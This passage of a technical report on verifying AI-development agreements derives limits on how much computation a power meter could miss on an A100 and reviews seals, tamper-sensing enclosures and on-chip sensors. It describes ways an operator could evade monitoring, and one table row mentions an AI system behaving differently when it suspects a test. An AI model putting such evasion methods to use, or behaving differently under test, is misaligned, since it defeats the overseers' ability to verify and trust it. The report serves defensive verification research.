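with F the operations per second, r the energy per operation and P₀ the overhead. Adding up the power over the whole measurement period gives the total energy

E = r̄C + E₀

where C is the number of operations, r̄ is their average energy cost, and E₀ is the energy that went on everything else. The verifier measures E and wants to know C, but does not know r̄ or E₀ exactly, and the operator can influence both.

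Suppose an A100 uses 200 joules in one second while multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues found that each such operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers in the matrices. The chip may therefore have done between 91 trillion and 182 trillion operations.

Many different workloads can produce the same reading, so the verifier can only work out a range of computation consistent with it. Kimpson and colleagues calculated this range for a meter with no error, so a more accurate meter would not narrow it. Watching for longer doesn't help either. Random errors average out, but the energy the verifier can't account for is seven times as large after a week as after a day.

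The ups and downs of the trace could help a little. If r and P₀ could vary freely, the shape of the trace would add no information about C beyond what the total provides. In real chips they vary less freely, because power can change only so fast and the control software follows certain patterns. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who modelled these limits could learn more, but they have not calculated how much.

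The operator and verifier also have to agree on what to count. A meter responds to every operation the hardware executes, including repeated ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that training software often repeats calculations to save memory, so an honest operator might declare 10²⁵ operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. The repeats will look like hidden work unless the declaration includes them.

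### Estimating the size of a training run

Energy is a much better guide when the operator is honest, because similar training runs use similar amounts of energy per operation. *FLOP Around and Find Out* describes an estimator that relies on this. It subtracts the energy used at idle and a fixed overhead from the energy reading, then divides the rest by a fixed amount of energy per operation. The author tested it on two V100s, an older type of data-centre GPU, using 88 small training workloads that varied in model size and settings but all used 16-bit numbers. For each of 200 random splits, the author used two thirds of the workloads to set the estimator's constants and the rest to test it.

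The median error was 12.9%. Adding readings of memory traffic and communication between the GPUs raised it to 15.1%. Replacing the simple formula with a small neural network reduced it to 10.4%. An earlier prototype by the same author, on a Jetson Orin Nano, had an error below 10%.

The estimator was then tested on workloads designed to mislead it. The strongest type raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. At that error, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would be estimated at 5.9 × 10²⁵. The neural network was the most accurate version on honest workloads and also the easiest to mislead. These attacks do not establish the maximum error, because one person designed both the estimator and the attacks, and another team might find worse ones. A verifier who wants a guarantee needs an upper limit on the work that the meter could miss.

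### Deriving the limit

Kimpson and colleagues call this limit β. To calculate it, they assumed that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran. A power meter cannot confirm the second assumption, so the verifier needs another check, such as re-running part of the work. If the declared work did not run, all the energy the verifier attributed to it could have gone into something else.

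Let r_lo and r_hi be the least and the most energy that a declared operation could use, and let C_dec be the number of declared operations. The verifier has grounds for an alarm only if the machine used more energy than honest work could explain:

E > r_hi·C_dec + E₀,hi

where E₀,hi is the highest plausible overhead. The declared work may in fact have cost only r_lo per operation, and the overhead may have been at its lowest. In that case, the machine could have used this much additional energy without an alarm:

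(r_hi − r_lo)·C_dec + ΔE₀

where ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible overhead. Dividing this by q, the least energy that a hidden operation could use, gives the largest number of hidden operations that the energy reading allows.

It is convenient to express this number in machines. One machine is C_max, the number of operations the chip could do in the measurement period if it ran at top speed in the declared format. In these units, the energy limit is

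s·h + b

where

- h = C_dec/C_max is the declared utilisation, the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up;
- s = (r_hi − r_lo)/q is the uncertainty in the cost of a declared operation, relative to the cost of a hidden one;
- b = ΔE₀/(q·C_max) is the amount of hidden work that the uncertainty in the overhead could pay for.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the chip can run the hidden work's number format γ times as fast as the declared one, at most (1 − h)γ machines of hidden work fit into that time. The hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the smaller one applies:

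β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)γ]

The energy limit rises with h, because more declared work means more uncertainty about its cost. The time limit falls with h and reaches zero when the declared work fills the chip. The operator chooses h, so the verifier can only guarantee the largest value of β. This occurs where the two limits are equal:

s·h + b = (1 − h)γ

Solving for h gives h* = (γ − b)/(s + γ), and putting this back into either limit gives

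β* = γ(s + b)/(s + γ)

This holds as long as b is smaller than γ. Otherwise, the overhead alone provides enough energy to fill an idle chip, and β* equals γ.

### The numbers for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy costs on an A100 and took the speeds from Nvidia's specifications.

| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per declared 16-bit operation | 1.10–2.19 picojoules | Matrix multiplications with different data and memory use |
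| Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules | Extra 8-bit multiplications added to a fixed ten-second test |
| Uncertainty in overhead | 41.2 watts | Idle readings from 62.9 to 96.2 watts, widened by 5% at each end for meter error |
| Top speed with 16-bit numbers | 312 trillion operations a second | Nvidia |
| Top speed with 8-bit integers | 624 trillion operations a second | Nvidia |

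A hidden operation can use less energy than the 0.786 picojoules per operation that the same researchers measured for the least energy-intensive work run on its own. That figure includes a share of the power the chip draws even when idle, and adding an operation to a machine that is already running does not increase this idle power.

The numbers give

s = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 watts/(0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

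γ = 624/312 = 2

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16 machines

The most computation could be hidden at a declared utilisation of 42%, or 131 trillion operations a second. An uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules in the energy each operation uses adds up to 143 watts, and the overhead brings the total to 184 watts. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, 184 watts could power 361 trillion hidden 8-bit operations a second, which is 1.16 times the chip's top speed with 16-bit numbers. The ratio can exceed 1 because the chip runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

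Ordinary training runs often have a utilisation close to this worst case. The research group Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs on many chips. But the chips spend much of the remaining time waiting for data from memory or the network, and other work could not necessarily use all of that time, though the formula assumes it could, and at full speed. When Kimpson and colleagues replaced Nvidia's top speeds with the speeds their own programs reached, the limit fell from 1.16 to 0.91.

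Most of the uncertainty comes from the data being processed. The A100 experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* suggests that input data can change the energy used per operation by a factor of about 1.74, after allowing for the GPU's slight loss of speed. This is close to Kimpson and colleagues' factor of 1.88.

### How much of the ambiguity is real

To reach 1.16 machines, the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work would all have to use as little energy as possible at the same time, which may be impossible on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also looked for a lower figure that they could demonstrate. On another A100, they compared pairs of ten-second runs. Both runs in a pair completed the same declared work and used about the same energy, but one also did undeclared work.

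The largest amount of undeclared work that still passed the energy test was 0.41 machines, at a declared utilisation of 21.6%, where the formula gives a limit of 0.72. For a verifier who knows only the energy and the declared number format, the true worst case on this hardware is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 machines.

The experiment shows that a meter cannot reliably count operations, but it does not show that anyone could hide 0.41 machines' worth of training. The hidden operations used 0.54 picojoules each, about a fifth of the energy the researchers measured per operation in a real neural network layer. The same energy would have powered only about 0.09 machines' worth of real layer operations.

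### What other knowledge is worth

A verifier who knows more than the total energy can set a tighter limit on how much computation could be hidden. Each row of the table adds to the knowledge and conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows | Condition | β*, in machines |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | The declared work ran in that format | 1.16 |
| What the declared work costs, from re-running it | The verifier knows the operator's clock speed, and costs on the two parties' chips differ by about 0.05 picojoules per operation | 0.34 |
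| What kind of work might be hidden | It costs at least as much per operation as the neural network layers the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| What state the chip was in | The chip was in use throughout | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work with the same data removes most of the uncertainty about how much energy it uses. The remaining uncertainty comes from the difference between the verifier's chip and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, but their evidence covers only one type of GPU. Measurements on three more A100s were within 2–3% of the first, and a difference of that size would give a limit of 0.29 to 0.32. A difference of 0.2 picojoules, which they use to represent chips from different manufacturers, would give a limit of 0.54.

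Chips of the same type can also differ by more than these four did. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) found that performance varied among GPUs of the same model by 8% on average within large clusters, and by up to 22%. The study measured performance rather than energy. If energy use varied by 8% too, the limit after re-running would be between about 0.40 and 0.51.

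The third row in the table depends on what the hidden work is for. The 0.51-picojoule floor comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured a layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, after converting it to 8-bit numbers. The layer processed real text in two configurations, which used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation. Allowing for measurement error, they set the new floor at 2.53 picojoules, so each unexplained joule could power only about a fifth as many hidden operations.

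This assumption is useful even without re-running. Putting the 2.53-picojoule floor and the original range of 1.10–2.19 into the formula gives a limit of about 0.40. But two configurations of one layer are weak evidence for a general rule, and Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful computation uses this much energy.

They also considered the case where the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, which they think is very likely if the aim is to train a frontier model. This assumption would lower the limit from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work.

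The last row excludes the lowest overhead readings, which came from a cold chip with no program loaded. A chip working throughout the measurement period cannot be in that state, so the uncertainty falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the limit. If the verifier could measure overhead directly through a trusted channel, the limit would fall to 0.030.

### The clock speed

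No verifier can meet the clock condition today. Voltage changes with clock speed and can change the energy an operation uses by a factor of about 1.5, so a verifier who re-runs the work at one clock speed could badly misjudge the energy it used at another. Without the operator's clock speed, the limit would stay at about 1 instead of falling to 0.34, and the two lower figures in the table would not hold either.

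Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to determine a chip's clock speed. The chip could sign its own clock readings, the data centre could lock its chips to one speed, or an antenna could pick up the clock's electromagnetic signal. None is ready for use. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues tracked an Arduino's clock with a nearby antenna, but a data hall contains thousands of chips running at similar speeds.

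The 1.16 figure is also less certain because Kimpson and colleagues' main measurements cover only the top of the clock range. The clock stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz during those measurements. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026) reports that an A100 has 80 clock settings, from 210 to 1,410 megahertz.

Other research suggests that operations can use less energy at lower clock speeds. Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, ran molecular simulations at different clock speeds on four types of Nvidia GPU. Above a certain speed, which depended on the chip and the program, power rose faster than performance. One A100 test used the least energy at 990 megahertz.

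If the minimum energy per operation, for both declared and hidden work, were 1.5 times lower than Kimpson and colleagues measured, the formula would give a limit of about 1.5 machines instead of 1.16. The higher figure probably overstates the problem, because a slower clock also leaves the chip with less capacity for hidden work.

### Beyond one A100

The formula is general, but the figures apply only to the A100. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) lists the top speed of a newer Nvidia GPU, the B300, as 150 trillion operations a second for 8-bit integers and 2,250 trillion for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit integers, γ would be 0.07 instead of 2, and hardly any hidden work would fit. But the B300 runs 8-bit floating-point numbers at 4,500 trillion operations a second, which brings γ back to 2.

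Energy use also depends on the number format on newer chips. In one test in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), a Blackwell chip drew about 17 watts with 4-bit numbers and 46 watts with 8-bit ones. These figures are for power rather than energy per operation, so a verifier would have to repeat the A100 measurements on each new type of chip.

Kimpson and colleagues also read the energy from the A100's own counter, which was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody had tampered with it. They took the 5% allowance from documentation for much older GPUs because Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's counter. A real verifier would use an external meter, which may also measure cooling and losses in the power supply.

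These extra loads can be large. On one cluster, Afzal and colleagues attributed about 27% of each server's power to parts such as fans, memory, storage and network equipment. These loads are also hard to infer from GPU readings. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) predicted a whole system's energy use from GPU readings for 12 language models, with average errors of 28.5% to 44.2%.

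Greater uncertainty about overhead matters most to a verifier who has already removed the other uncertainties. Doubling this uncertainty would raise the lowest limit by two thirds, from 0.059 to 0.098, but would raise the 1.16 limit by only about a tenth, to 1.28.

The verifier can reduce this problem by putting meters closer to the chips, but this costs more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a few standard meters may be enough for a whole data centre, whereas measuring each chip precisely may require thousands of sensors and changes to the servers. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. They could check the meter readings against the building's cooling equipment and the heat the building gives off.

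There is no equivalent limit for a whole data centre yet. Each chip has its own utilisation and spare capacity, and the operator decides how to divide the declared work among them. Kimpson and colleagues leave the calculation as an open problem.

Scaling the single-chip limits up to a data centre with 100,000 A100s gives a rough estimate of how long hidden work would take to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the former US executive order. It would take about 32 days at the 1.16 limit and about 21 months at the 0.059 limit. The 32-day figure includes operations on zeros, which could not train anything, so a hidden training run of that size would take longer. The 21-month figure holds only if the verifier knows the clock speed of every chip.

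## Tamper evidence for chips, enclosures and sensors

Kimpson and colleagues calculated all their limits on the assumption that nobody can forge the power meter's readings. If the operator of a 10-megawatt data centre altered its meter to read 5% low, the unreported 500 kilowatts could power about 700 H100s, and the readings alone might never reveal them.

An operator could also interfere with the other methods by moving a coil to a different cable, editing a stored reference recording, or extracting a signing key, as researchers have done with server enclaves. Even a timed challenge, which needs no sensor near the chip, relies on the operator not having altered the hardware that answers it. Nobody can watch all this equipment all the time, so an inspector who returns after weeks or months has to be able to tell whether somebody has tampered with it.

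### What an inspector can conclude

Tamper evidence, such as a torn seal, shows an inspector that somebody got in, but usually not when or what they did. An intact seal suggests that nobody has got in since the inspector applied it, but provides no evidence about what happened before then. The harder the seal is to fake, the stronger the evidence.

Tamper resistance makes interference slow or expensive, for example by encasing a circuit board in hard resin. It limits what could have happened between inspections, although it leaves no record of interference. If getting through the resin and repairing it takes a month, an operator cannot do it between fortnightly inspections. This reasoning fails if somebody finds a faster method.

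With tamper response, the device detects interference and reacts, usually by erasing its secret keys. This protects the keys even if no inspector comes for a year. The inspector then finds a device that can no longer sign its readings, but a flat battery or a false alarm could have the same effect. An operator could also trigger the response on purpose to stop the verifier from getting signed readings.

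The right choice depends partly on whether the operator cares about being caught. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish covert opponents, who will spend a lot on an attack but want to keep it secret, from open ones, who don't care if it is discovered. Tamper evidence can deter a covert opponent but does little against an open one.

Ansari argues for making AI hardware tamper-evident, as in International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, rather than impossible to break into. This is more realistic, but it requires frequent inspections. A large training run takes weeks or months, so an inspector who came once a year might find a broken seal only after the operator had finished the model.

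### Seals

A seal should be easy to remove but hard to put back unnoticed. Many seals have serial numbers so that an inspector can tell if somebody has replaced one, but a forger can print the same number on a replacement. A random feature that even the manufacturer can't reproduce, such as the positions of glitter particles in a coat of varnish, is safer. The inspector photographs the pattern when applying the seal and checks it against the photograph on the next visit.

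The IAEA, which checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, has used seals of this kind for decades. Before issuing a metal seal, its technicians record random marks on the inside of the cap. Inspectors later bring the seal back to headquarters, where technicians compare the marks with the record. Another type uses a bundle of optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some fibres at random, and the inspector can photograph the resulting pattern of light and dark dots without removing the seal.

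In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory used quick, low-tech methods to defeat all 79 types of seal they examined, some of which were in use or under consideration for nuclear security. Johnston and Garcia extended the work to 94 types in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*. Los Alamos reported that its team needed between three seconds and two hours to defeat a seal, and four minutes on average. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added less than a second to the time needed to defeat it.

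The same researchers argued that seals can still be useful if people use them properly, and thought that small, cheap changes could greatly improve many of the 79 types. According to DC Velocity's *it's in the way that you use it*, the team later defeated more than 200 types of cargo seal and concluded that how people use a seal matters more than which one they choose. Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, says that any seal can be defeated and that the best choice depends partly on the opponent, the container and the inspectors' training.

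New Jersey's voting machines show what can happen without a good inspection procedure. The state relied on seals to show that nobody had replaced the vote-counting software. In *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, Appel (2011) describes examining several successive sealing schemes as an expert witness in a lawsuit and finding all of them ineffective. One scheme used six kinds of seal in nine places on each machine, and Johnston defeated every kind in front of the judge. He also testified that he had never seen more than three seals on one system, even in nuclear safeguards. He said that using so many reduces security because inspectors cannot give each one enough attention.

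Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008* also reports that poll workers forgot to write down the seals' serial numbers about half the time. Without the original number, nobody can tell whether a seal has been replaced. Some seals could cause false alarms. When the state's director of elections demonstrated one type of adhesive tape, he ruined nine pieces before he found a usable one, and the pieces he did apply had gaps that an inspector could mistake for tampering.

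In February 2010, the court ordered the state to write a proper procedure, with training for inspectors and standard ways of recording serial numbers. The state missed the July deadline, and by September it had not chosen its seals. A better procedure would not have been enough. A team at Argonne National Laboratory had shown in 2009 that an attacker could make the machine miscount votes by altering a part that none of the seals protected. Similarly, a perfect seal on the lid of a server in a data centre would do little good if the operator could reach the sensor's cable from outside.

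A good inspection procedure takes a lot of work at the scale of a data centre. A site with 100,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. At two minutes each, one inspector would need about ten working weeks to check them all. As with altered chips, if the operator had tampered with 1% of the servers, a random sample of 300 would probably include one of them, and checking the sample would take ten hours. But inspectors also have to recognise the damage. If they notice only half of all disturbed seals, they need to check about 600 servers for the same chance of finding one. Checking more servers doesn't help if they haven't learned to spot the particular trick used.

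### Conductive meshes and the IBM coprocessors

A conductive mesh can detect an intrusion without an inspection. It consists of long, winding electrical tracks that line an enclosure, and a circuit inside measures them continuously. If a drill cuts a track, the connection breaks and the device erases its keys. In a layout without gaps, any drill at least twice as wide as the track will cut one, so a mesh with tracks 0.15 millimetres wide can detect every hole of 0.3 millimetres or more.

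IBM's secure coprocessors, cards that store keys and carry out cryptographic operations inside a server, are classic examples of tamper-protected hardware. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues) describes how IBM protected one of them, the 4765. A flexible envelope surrounds the electronics, with four layers of tracks and gaps of at most 0.3 millimetres in the most sensitive layer. Hard, opaque resin covers the envelope. The layout of the tracks varies between devices, so studying one card helps less in attacking another.

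Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, report that the security researcher Ross Anderson analysed an earlier model, the 4758, and found that it protected well against physical attacks. They knew of no publicly reported, successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art module of this kind. This is encouraging, but manufacturers keep many details secret, so outsiders have had less chance to find weaknesses than with an open design.

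A battery has to power the mesh continuously from the day the device leaves the factory, since an attacker could otherwise cut and repair the mesh while it was off. Staat and colleagues say that even a brief loss of power must count as a loss of integrity. Vibration and extreme temperatures during transport can cause false alarms, so suppliers typically ship these modules in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specifies an operating range of only 10 to 35°C for the 4765.

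### What the FIPS levels require

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, devices that protect and use keys. It has four levels of physical security, each adding to the requirements of the level below.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Normal production-quality components |
| 2 | An opaque casing, with seals, coatings or locks that show tampering |
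| 3 | A strong casing or hard coating, erasure of keys when somebody opens a cover, and either protection against extreme temperatures and voltages or tests showing that they do not compromise security |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, with erasure of keys, and active protection against extreme temperatures and voltages and against deliberately induced faults |

Test laboratories check these features by examining the device and trying to bypass them. At level 2, for example, they check whether opening the case leaves visible evidence, and at level 3 whether opening a cover erases the keys.

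Staat and colleagues give two examples certified under the previous version, FIPS 140-2. Amazon's key-management module has level 3 physical security, with a hard metal case and a switch that triggers erasure. IBM's 4767 coprocessor reached level 4 with a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature.

A higher certification level does not always mean a stronger enclosure. Hewlett-Packard had a module certified at both level 3 and level 4, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could find was that the level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range. The module's mesh had tracks 1 millimetre wide, far coarser than IBM's.

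Certifiers also assume that some attack will always be possible, and they assess how much effort it would take. A certificate for the device that signs a sensor's readings would therefore be useful evidence, but not proof, that the signing key is safe.

### Enclosures that produce their own key

Immler and colleagues removed the need for a battery by turning the enclosure into a physically unclonable function. Their cover has 16 transmitting and 16 receiving electrodes. The capacitance between each transmitter and each receiver is small and varies slightly because of manufacturing differences. A circuit under the cover compares the transmitters in pairs, which gives 8 × 16 = 128 readings, and uses them to derive the key that unlocks the device's data.

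If someone drills through the cover while the power is off, the readings will be different when the device next starts, and the device will be unable to recover the key. The circuit also checks for broken tracks at start-up and monitors the cover while the device is running.

A 0.3-millimetre hole cuts at least one transmitter and one receiver. It disturbs all 16 readings from the transmitter's pair and all 8 from the receiver. One reading belongs to both groups, so the total is 8 + 16 − 1 = 23. Each reading contributes about 3.46 bits of unpredictable information to the key, so the hole destroys

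23 × 3.46 ≈ 80 bits

An attacker who could test a billion guesses a second would need about 38 million years to try every possibility.

Repairs make the attack more realistic. The researchers drilled a 5-millimetre hole and reconnected the broken tracks with fine wire, which reduced the loss to 62 bits. A thousand computers, each testing a billion guesses a second, could search those 2^62 possibilities in about two months. With a repaired 0.3-millimetre hole, only 8 readings changed enough to matter, a loss of about 28 bits, which one such computer could search in less than a second.

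The enclosure would still have detected both attacks, because a separate measurement of total capacitance changed noticeably. The researchers had also made the larger repair easier by doing part of it from the inside before fitting the cover. An attacker who drilled a single 0.3-millimetre hole would have trouble doing anything useful through it.

Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers to study how they vary, but reported only seven types of drilling attack. Their results show how the cover responds to damage but are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

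Like other physically unclonable functions, these enclosures need error correction to handle noise. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* points out that this correction can also undo the effects of an attack. The designer has to allow enough correction for an intact device to start reliably, but not so much that the device can still recover its key after someone has drilled through the cover.

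### Radio waves inside a server

A mesh around an entire server would be expensive and hard to reopen for repairs. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside the case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so a foreign object changes the signal.

The system first records the signal's strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. It then repeats the measurement and calculates the difference at each frequency:

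d = 1 − 2ab/(a² + b²)

where a is the current strength and b is the strength in the reference recording. If the two are equal, d is 0. If one is twice the other, d is 0.2, and it approaches 1 as they move further apart. Because only the ratio matters, a change in a weak signal counts as much as the same relative change in a strong one. The system averages d over the frequencies and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

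The researchers tested this for ten days on a working Dell server, whose processors alternated between idle and full load. A robot repeatedly pushed a 1-millimetre-thick needle 40 millimetres into the case through 117 holes in the lid. Before the test, they excluded the 30% of frequencies that varied most during normal operation.

With the threshold set just high enough to avoid false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 holes. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. But the researchers chose the threshold using the same ten days of data, so false alarms might occur on other days. They also tested only the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The system was largely insensitive in another part, which would have needed more antennas.

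Fans can cause much worse problems. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) tested a thinner needle in a desktop computer, using a much narrower frequency range to avoid interfering with other radio equipment. They also added a panel of 64 small, electronically adjustable reflectors to reduce the fan's effect on the signal.

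| Fan | Reflectors | Threshold | False alarms | Needle insertions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Random settings | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| On | Random settings | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| On | Random settings | Raised for the fan | 0% | 77% |
| On | Adjusted for the fan | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| On | Adjusted for the fan | Reset with fan on | 0% | 23% |

The reflectors solved most of the fan problem, but the system still missed about a fifth of the needle insertions. The zeros in the false-alarm column are weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the researchers set those thresholds at the highest value they saw without a needle. Staat and colleagues' equipment took about four readings a second, or 345,600 a day. One false alarm in 10,000 readings would mean about 35 a day, so a real system would need to detect a persistent change before erasing any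 keys.

An attacker might also send a radio signal to cancel the change the tampering causes. Changing the reflectors to secret, random settings makes this harder, because the attacker cannot predict which signal to send.

### Sensors on the chip

Some attacks target the chip itself. High-performance chips usually sit face down in their packages, with the back of the silicon facing up. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker who exposes the back can observe the operating transistors or disturb them with a laser. Traditional on-chip shields are among the metal wiring on the front, so they don't cover the back.

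On 12 November 2026, AMD announced Versal TR (for "tamper-resistant"), a family of chips with protection on the back (announcement reproduced in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). Each chip has a second piece of silicon bonded to its back, with sensors that cover the entire surface. The sensors detect physical attacks, and the chip will not start if somebody has tampered with or removed the protective layer. AMD expects to supply the first samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028.

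TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* points to a footnote in which AMD says that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified types of attack. Independent laboratories cannot test AMD's sensors until samples are available, so there is no independent evidence yet of how many attacks the sensors catch or how often they raise false alarms. The French research institute CEA-Leti had already presented a shield for the back of a chip in 2017, but high costs have limited the use of such protection.

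Versal TR chips are for embedded equipment such as defence and industrial systems, not for training large models. The fastest performs 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 624 trillion for an A100 from 2020. AMD did not announce this protection for its server processors. Such a chip might be more useful to a verifier inside a sensor unit, where it could analyse the readings and protect the key used to sign them.

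### Heat and repairs in an AI server

The eight H100s in a typical server can give off a total of 5.6 kilowatts of heat. IBM's resin and plastic envelope would trap that heat, making it a poor enclosure for such a machine. Liquid cooling removes the heat, but the pipes have to pass through the enclosure, and an intruder could try to get in beside them. O'Gara and colleagues note that much hardware security research concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards, and expect that adapting it to AI chips may take substantial work.

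Liquid cooling might help radio sensing by reducing the need for fans, but water absorbs radio waves, and flowing coolant could also change the signal. Both radio experiments used machines with fans, so their error rates may not apply to a liquid-cooled server.

False alarms also matter more in a large data centre. If each of 12,500 servers had one false alarm every ten years, the site would have more than three a day. A training run that uses all the servers might have to stop each time. O'Gara and colleagues list responses that range from deleting the key a GPU needs to boot, to physically destroying the chip. No operator would accept the destructive responses at three false alarms a day.

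Technicians also need to open servers for repairs. If they open 1% of the servers each month, they break the seals on about four a day. An inspector would have to watch each repair and apply a new seal, or the operator could use repairs as cover for tampering. Radio sensing avoids replacing a mesh, because the verifier can record a new reference after the repair. But if somebody has hidden a device in the server, the new reference will include it and later checks won't flag it.

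The verifier could reduce these problems by sealing only the sensor's electronics, clock and signing key in a box about the size of an IBM coprocessor, and leaving the GPUs accessible. The box would stay cooler than one that also held the GPUs, and would rarely need opening. Its cable and the GPU's power supply would still be exposed, so inspectors would have to check those separately.

### Equipment in the other side's custody

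Seals are mostly used to protect an owner's goods from outsiders, but in AI verification the owner is the suspect. Appel describes a similar problem with ballot boxes. Election officials keep the boxes after the vote, and the same officials may be in charge of checking the seals at a recount. If they are corrupt, they can hire dishonest inspectors or fail to train the inspectors they hire.

In elections in the 1890s, representatives of every party looked inside the empty ballot box in the morning, stayed beside it all day, and watched the count in the evening. No party was ever alone with the box, so nobody had to trust a seal. Inspectors can't stand beside thousands of servers all year, but they can use the same approach at important moments, such as when they install a sensor or record a reference.

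The IAEA leaves its own equipment in facilities run by the countries it inspects. Its surveillance cameras sit in tamper-indicating housings, and digital signatures reveal whether their pictures were altered on the way to the inspectors. A verifier of AI hardware could use the same kinds of housings and signatures for power sensors and their readings. The photographs of seals need the same protection as the reference recordings, since an operator who could edit the photographs could make a replacement seal look genuine.

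Hardware is also vulnerable to tampering during delivery. Staat and colleagues cite leaked documents indicating that the US National Security Agency intercepted hardware in transit and altered it in ways the recipient was very unlikely to notice. An enclosure that produces its own key can help because it needs no battery in transit and can check its own integrity on arrival, but it cannot show that the manufacturer built the sensor honestly.

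The operator also has reason to be suspicious, because the verifier's sensor might secretly record more than the two sides agreed. Each side would therefore like to examine the equipment in private before it is used, but whichever side does so last could alter it. Random selection can help. Suppose the verifier brings 20 seemingly identical sensors. The operator chooses 10 at random to take apart, and the two sides install the other 10 together. If the verifier had rigged 5 of the 20, the operator would have only a 1.6% chance of missing all of them, assuming it can recognise a rigged sensor by taking it apart. This is much easier with a simple coil and a slow converter than with a complex chip.

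The verifier can use the same method later to check whether the operator has altered any sensors. If the operator has altered 10 of the 100 sensors in the building, a verifier who takes 20 at random back to its laboratory has a 90% chance of finding at least one altered sensor. The visit has to be unannounced, or the operator could put the original sensors back before the inspectors arrive.

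## From a verified computation to a claim about AI behaviour

If every seal is intact, every sensor passes inspection, and every other check is consistent with what the operator declared, the verifier has good evidence of what the hardware computed. But people who worry about AI mostly want to know how a system will behave, for example whether it will help somebody plan a cyberattack. The verifier needs six premises to reach a conclusion about that.

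| Premise | Best available evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | A signature made with its factory key | The owner may extract the key, and the signature does not cover the circuits |
| It ran the declared code | Signed digests of the software, plus re-running a random sample of the work | Digests describe the software as the machine loaded it, not as it ran |
| It used the declared weights | Re-running a random sample of answers | The sample may miss changes that are brief or affect only rare requests |
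| Nothing else ran | Sensor readings that match recordings of declared work, plus an inventory of chips | Undeclared chips, and hidden work too small to measure |
| The measuring equipment was intact | Seals, enclosures that erase their keys, and inspections | The operator has the equipment to itself between visits |
| The declared system behaves acceptably | Tests of its behaviour, plus monitoring in use | The system may behave differently when it suspects a test |

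Recent findings show that the hardware premises can fail in practice. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher disturbed an Nvidia chip's power supply during start-up and wrote to fuses that Nvidia had meant to lock. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports a flaw that let outsiders crash the software that publishes GPU telemetry on hundreds of servers. A crash is easier to notice than a forged reading, but an operator who wanted a gap in the record could crash the software and blame a hacker.

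The conclusion needs all six premises to be true. If pᵢ is the probability of premise i, then however the premises are related,

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all six) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

Suppose the verifier is 99% sure of each of the first five and 60% sure of the last. The probability that all six hold is between 55% and 60%. Perfect evidence for the first five would raise it to exactly 60%, and raising it further would require better evidence about behaviour.

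### Why physical signals do not bear on behaviour

Sensors cannot supply that evidence. Let E be a power trace, and suppose the verifier already knows which code, weights and requests the chip processed. Then

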